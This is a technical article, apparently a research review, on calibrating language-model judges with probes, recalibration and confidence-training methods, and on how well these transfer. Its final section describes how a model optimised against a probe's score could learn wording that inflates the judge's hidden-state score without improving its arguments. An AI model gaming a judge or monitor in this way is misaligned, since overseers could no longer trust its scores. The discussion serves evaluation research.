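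Temperature scaling can't correct this judge, because at any temperature a raw 50% stays at 50% and a raw 10% stays below 50%. It can make a judge more or less confident in its verdicts, but it can't make a lenient judge stricter. Isotonic regression would correct both groups exactly. It requires that the corrected probability never fall as the raw score rises. If the judge had also given 20% to another 100 arguments, 40 of them flawed, isotonic regression would therefore merge these with the arguments at 10% and give them all 45%. Its flexibility helps with large samples, but in small ones it tends to fit noise.

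None of these corrections can improve the ranking much, because their only input is the raw score. As with Judge A, they can't separate arguments that share a score. Temperature and Platt scaling leave the AUROC unchanged as long as T and A are positive, while isotonic regression can change it slightly by merging neighbouring scores into ties.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A correction fitted on one set of arguments will be wrong for a set with a different share of flaws. If r is the old base rate and r′ the new one, the adjustment is

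new odds = old odds × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]

In the example, 125 of the 200 labelled arguments were flawed, so r is 0.625. If only 20% of the new arguments are flawed, the odds are multiplied by 0.15. A corrected probability of 75% has odds of 3, which become 0.45, or a probability of 31%. A corrected probability of 50% becomes 13%.

The formula assumes that the mix of scores has not changed among flawed arguments or among sound ones. This assumption fails if the new flaws are subtler. When it holds, a user can estimate the new base rate, r′, without new labels. The judge gave its higher score to 60% of the flawed arguments and to a third of the sound ones. If it now gives that score to 38.7% of all arguments, then 0.6r′ + 0.333(1 − r′) = 0.387, so r′ is 0.2.

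### Meta's probes for judges

Radharapu and colleagues fitted linear probes to eight judge models that compare two responses and pick the better one. Each judge reasons before giving its verdict and is prompted to express any doubt as it reasons. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the network. It is trained to minimise the Brier score, with a label of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

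The training set contained 4,000 pairs of responses. Half paired a correct response with an incorrect one, on questions about mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. In the other half, a person had preferred one response. Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. They also used two datasets outside the training data, the relatively easy RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The table shows the ECEs for Qwen 32B.

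| Test | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten-sample vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, one correct | about 78% | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Held-out human preferences | 67.2% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 79.7% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 93.8% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

For all eight judges, the probe did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench, though the difference on JudgeBench was negligible for GPT-OSS-20B.

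Differences in accuracy explain most of this. A judge that gave 91% every time would have had an ECE of 0.113 on JudgeBench and 0.028 on RewardBench, almost the same as Qwen 32B's stated confidence. The stated numbers could therefore look well calibrated on RewardBench just because the judge was right about that often. The probe was trained on verdicts that were right only about 72% of the time, and its probabilities were too low on RewardBench, where 94% were right. They did rise somewhat, since an ECE of 0.106 means they averaged at least 83%. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative and suggest that this suits medical or legal uses, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. But a reviewer would then spend time checking many verdicts that were right.

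Changing the training penalty didn't remove the trade-off. In a separate comparison using Qwen 32B, probes trained to minimise the logarithmic score had a lower ECE on RewardBench than probes trained to minimise the Brier score (0.080 against 0.148), but a higher ECE on JudgeBench (0.153 against 0.084).

The probe's advantage on JudgeBench also came mostly from the scale of its numbers, since it ranked verdicts about as well as stated confidence did. The probe's AUROC was 0.712 against 0.692 for Qwen 32B, and 0.620 against 0.645 for GPT-OSS-20B. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same 4,000 pairs might therefore have produced much of the improvement, but the comparison used the raw numbers. The probe's advantage over voting is clearer, because it needs one run of the judge instead of ten. But it requires access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and a developer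 who retrains the judge may have to refit the probe.

### Probes that score reasoning

Other probes score a solution or its steps, which is closer to judging an argument. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) presents LiLaVe, which applies decision trees to hidden states from five layers and the last 16 tokens of a solution, then averages the results. LiLaVe predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's final answers were right with an AUROC of 0.88 on competition mathematics and 0.86 on school mathematics, after training on 1,000 problems of each type. Llama's own confidence ratings, from 1 to 10, had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.68.

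LiLaVe can also score text that another model wrote. When Llama read competition solutions by Phi-3.5-mini, a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.91, close to the 0.93 from a probe on Phi's own. This is encouraging for judges, which mostly read arguments they didn't write. But the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Piotrowski and colleagues consider right answers with flawed reasoning rare. That may be true of school problems, but such answers were not rare among the competition solutions that Guo and colleagues graded.

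*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores individual steps instead. Its probe is a small neural network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that reads a model's internal states while the model writes. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself labelled the training steps, with access to the correct final answer. The paper measures how well the probe finds wrong steps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, averaged over all cut-offs. On planning and general knowledge, four versions of the probe scored 0.62 to 0.67, while the best process reward model scored 0.60. On university-level proofs, the probes scored 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the best process reward model and 0.15 for random scores.

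These results concern ranking. ReProbe's scores need a correction to be used as probabilities, because Ni and colleagues gave wrong steps, which are rare, extra weight in training. If 10% of steps were wrong and each wrong step counted nine times, a step with a 10% chance of being wrong would get a score of 50%. The base-rate formula corrects this, with r = 0.5 and r′ = 0.1.

Ni and colleagues also improved the ranking, which takes more than rescaling, by fitting a logistic regression on the scores of both ReProbe and a process reward model. On the university proofs, the combination scored 0.318, against 0.301 for the process reward model and 0.260 for ReProbe. The gain is small, but correcting either score alone could not have reliably produced it.

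### Rewarding an honest number

A model that states a calibrated probability would spare its users the probe, but ordinary rewards for right answers ignore the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues change the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

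reward = y − (c − y)²

The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is p² − (p − c)². For any answer, the best confidence to state is c = p. The reward is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. A judge that reports only the probability of a flaw has no answer to choose, so the Brier penalty is enough.

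Damani and colleagues report that RLCR calibrated their model better than both ordinary training and a separate classifier fitted afterwards, with little loss of accuracy. But a similar reward failed when Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. They did little tuning, so the failure shows only that calibration isn't easy to achieve. A likely reason is that the model almost never wrote a low number, as in the calibration training of Qwen3 8B described earlier.

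Jenane and colleagues sample several answers to a question, measure how much they vary in meaning, and use Platt scaling to turn this spread into a probability of error. They then reward the model for stating a probability close to that target, rather than scoring each stated probability against a single right or wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions, this gave an ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.157 after training with a Brier reward, and the AUROCs were similar (0.815 and 0.834). Like repeated sampling, such a target misses mistakes that a model makes every time.

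### Teaching the model to state the probe's number

Xi and colleagues had more success with ordinary fine-tuning on text in which they had replaced the stated numbers. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation, works as follows:

1. Qwen3-14B answers trivia questions 20 times each, writing its reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. A linear probe reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
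3. Software replaces every confidence number in the text with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model had given a wrong answer 85% confidence, and the text now says 66%.
4. Another model checks that the wording still fits the number, so that "definitely true" doesn't appear next to 35%.
5. The version of Qwen3-14B from before its chat and reasoning training learns from 10,000 of these texts.

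After this training, the model states its confidence without a probe. On new trivia questions, its ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original model. On three unfamiliar collections of factual questions, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training without the replaced numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so replacing the numbers produced nearly all of the improvement in ECE. When Xi and colleagues labelled every answer to a question with the probe's average for that question, the ECE on the unfamiliar collections fell further, to 0.099.

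Surprisingly, more accurate labels led to worse calibration. Xi and colleagues also trained the model on the share of a question's 20 answers that were right, which estimated its true accuracy more closely than the probe did. The ECE on unfamiliar questions was then 0.227. Much of the difference came from questions that the models almost never got right, on which this version still stated an average confidence of 29%, compared with 22% for the version trained on the probe's numbers. The suggested explanation, which the experiments support but don't establish, is that a model can learn to report what its hidden states already encode but has to memorise anything else in the labels question by question.

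### Training needs examples of doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a failure that shows how much the choice of training examples matters. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set the confidence the model was trained to state for it, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

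The training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low targets, so the model trained almost entirely on high targets and learned to output a high number every time.

Cacioli then removed the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled at random, the AUROC was 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the targets to the right questions. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. The accuracy loss also remained. Cacioli made this unregistered change after seeing the failure and tested only one small model, so the improvement needs replication.

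A judge's training set could have the same defect. If it contains only sound proofs and proofs with glaring errors, the judge gets no practice at giving moderate probabilities to proofs that are hard to assess.

### Several arguments for the same claim

Xi and colleagues' probe is much better at predicting which questions the model can answer than which of its answers are right. On trivia, its AUROC over all answers was 0.948. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.743 on trivia and 0.650 over all four collections. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer. The trained model seems to have inherited this weakness. When it answered each trivia question 16 times, the answer with the highest stated confidence was right 77.8% of the time and the most common answer 78.6%, although at least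 one of the 16 was right for 87.2% of the questions.

The weakness would matter more for a judge comparing several proofs of one theorem. With factual questions, a user can choose the most common answer instead, but the proofs all reach the same conclusion, so counting conclusions can't help. A judge whose score mainly reflects the difficulty of the theorem will give every proof a similar probability of being flawed, perhaps 30%. Those probabilities can be perfectly calibrated over many theorems and still give a user almost no help in deciding which proof to trust.

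Combining these probabilities can also be misleading, because flaws in different proofs of the same theorem may not be independent. If five proofs of a theorem each have an independent 30% chance of a flaw, the chance that all five are flawed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But if the writer can prove 70% of such theorems and always fails on the rest, each proof still has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the chance that all five are flawed is also 30%. Testers can check for this problem by computing the AUROC separately for each claim, using only claims with both sound and flawed arguments.

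Another approach is to train the judge on competing solutions to the same problem. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, do this with what they call an explanatory verifier. A version of Qwen3-8B reads a problem and two solutions, writes an analysis, and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The reward for a rating v is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual outcome, where the probability of "right" is

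0.1 + 0.08v

The lowest rating stands for a 10% chance that the solution is right, and the highest for a 90% chance. A judge that thinks a solution has a 70% chance of being right scores best on average by writing 7.5 rather than 7. It should write 10 for anything above 90%, so the rating can't distinguish a 10% chance of an error from a 1% chance. A reviewer who wants to skip arguments with less than a 5% chance of a flaw would need a wider range.

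At the start of training, the verifier gave almost everything a high score. By the end, it was much better at recognising pairs in which both solutions were wrong, a case where voting fails if the two answers match. Its ratings of right and wrong solutions to competition problems were also further apart. This is evidence of better discrimination. Garg and colleagues call it better calibration, but it doesn't show how often solutions with a given rating were right. They removed proof questions from the training data, because software can't reliably check them, and used only mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. The results therefore don't show how well the verifier would compare two proofs.

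### Labels and unfamiliar arguments

All of these methods need labels, and most of the experiments took them from an answer key. When an argument has no checkable answer, expert graders or a model must label it instead. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's labels with human labels on 1,000 steps from planning, general knowledge and university proofs, and the labels matched on about 90% of the steps. Label errors at that rate would pull a probe's probabilities towards 50%.

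Estimating the share of flawed arguments at a given score to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 labelled arguments with that score if the share is near 10%, and about 385 if it is near 50%.

Several of the studies also tested their methods on a kind of question not used for fitting. In each pair of figures, the left number is for the kind used for fitting and the right number is for the new kind.

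| Method | Change of material | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic correction of stated confidence | Trivia to other factual questions | 0.825 → 0.714 | 0.013 → 0.274 |
| Probe-guided self-distillation | Trivia to other factual questions | 0.928 → 0.783 | 0.024 → 0.113 |
| Linear probe | Trivia to competition mathematics | 0.948 → 0.864 | 0.015 → 0.398 |
| Training with a Brier reward | Factual questions to school mathematics | 0.834 → 0.669 | 0.157 → 0.333 |
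| Training on the spread of answers | Factual questions to school mathematics | 0.815 → 0.667 | 0.072 → 0.032 |
| LiLaVe | Competition mathematics to linear equations | 0.88 → 0.53 | – |

Ranking and calibration can fail separately. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on trivia still ranked solutions to competition problems well, but its probabilities were far too low, since the model was right on 94% of those problems and only 73% of the trivia questions. Fitting a new correction on a few hundred labelled solutions would probably fix that. It couldn't fix LiLaVe's score on linear equations, because the ranking there was barely better than guessing. The direction of transfer also mattered, since the version of LiLaVe trained on school mathematics reached 0.87 on linear equations and 0.84 on competition problems.

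The isotonic correction's large error probably comes partly from the change in base rate, because the model answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly but only 26% of the others. Adjusting for this change might have helped, but the drop in AUROC shows that the scores also became less informative. Jenane and colleagues' method is the only one in the table whose ECE improved on unfamiliar questions. The improvement may be partly luck, because the method's AUROC fell as much as that of the Brier reward, and a method can have a low ECE without ranking answers well.

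RLCR has had a similar problem with hard questions. Xi and colleagues quote figures from Damani and colleagues that put its ECE at 0.06 on TriviaQA, where the model answered 61% of questions correctly, and at 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it answered 12% correctly. The RLCR training used neither dataset.

None of these tests moved a method from one kind of argument to another, such as from algebra proofs to legal reasoning. Anyone doing this should label a sample of the new arguments, check that the score still ranks them correctly, and only then refit the correction.

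Some wrong answers still get a high probability whichever correction is used. Xi and colleagues shuffled the options in a multiple-choice test and looked at questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer in every order. The probe gave these answers an average probability of 67%, and every other method averaged at least 65%.

### Choosing or training for a high score

A calibrated probability applies to arguments chosen in the same way as the labelled ones used for calibration. It can mislead when someone generates many arguments and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose a writer produces 16 flawed proofs and a judge has an independent 14.6% chance of accepting each, which is the rate at which GPT-5 accepted wrong olympiad proofs. The judge then has a 92% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.854¹⁶). The real figure may be lower because judges tend to repeat their mistakes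 on similar proofs.

There is some evidence of this effect for probes. Piotrowski and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and kept the one their probe, LiLaVe, scored highest. With many samples, this did worse than an ordinary majority vote, perhaps because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that the probe scored highly. Weighting the votes by the probe's scores did better than either method.

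Selecting answers by ReProbe's score gave mixed results. On a standard set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B was right 92.4% of the time with a single attempt. Picking the best of ten complete solutions by ReProbe's score raised this slightly, to between 92.7% and 94.4%. A more intensive search, which used the score to choose among up to 25 continuations at every step, reached 82% to 90%, and the same search with process reward models did no better. The heavier selection may have favoured steps that scored well but were wrong, or accuracy may have fallen because searching step by step changes how the model writes. On calendar planning, however, the same search raised accuracy from 23.5% to between 40% and 48%.

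Training a model to raise the probe's score would optimize that score more strongly than selection does. A linear probe's score rises whenever the hidden state moves in the direction of the probe's weights, whether or not the argument has improved. A model rewarded for writing arguments that score well could learn wording that moves the judge's hidden states in that direction. If developers trained the judge to raise the score, its hidden states could shift without any change in the arguments. Probe-guided self-distillation avoids this because it trains the model to copy the probe's number and doesn't reward a higher one.

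None of these studies trained a model to raise a probe's score, so it is unclear how quickly such training would make the probabilities unreliable. Giving uncertain verdicts less weight in training, as Radharapu and colleagues suggest, would create some pressure to raise the score. A developer who did this could periodically label a new sample of the trained model's arguments and check whether the probe's probabilities still matched the share that were flawed.
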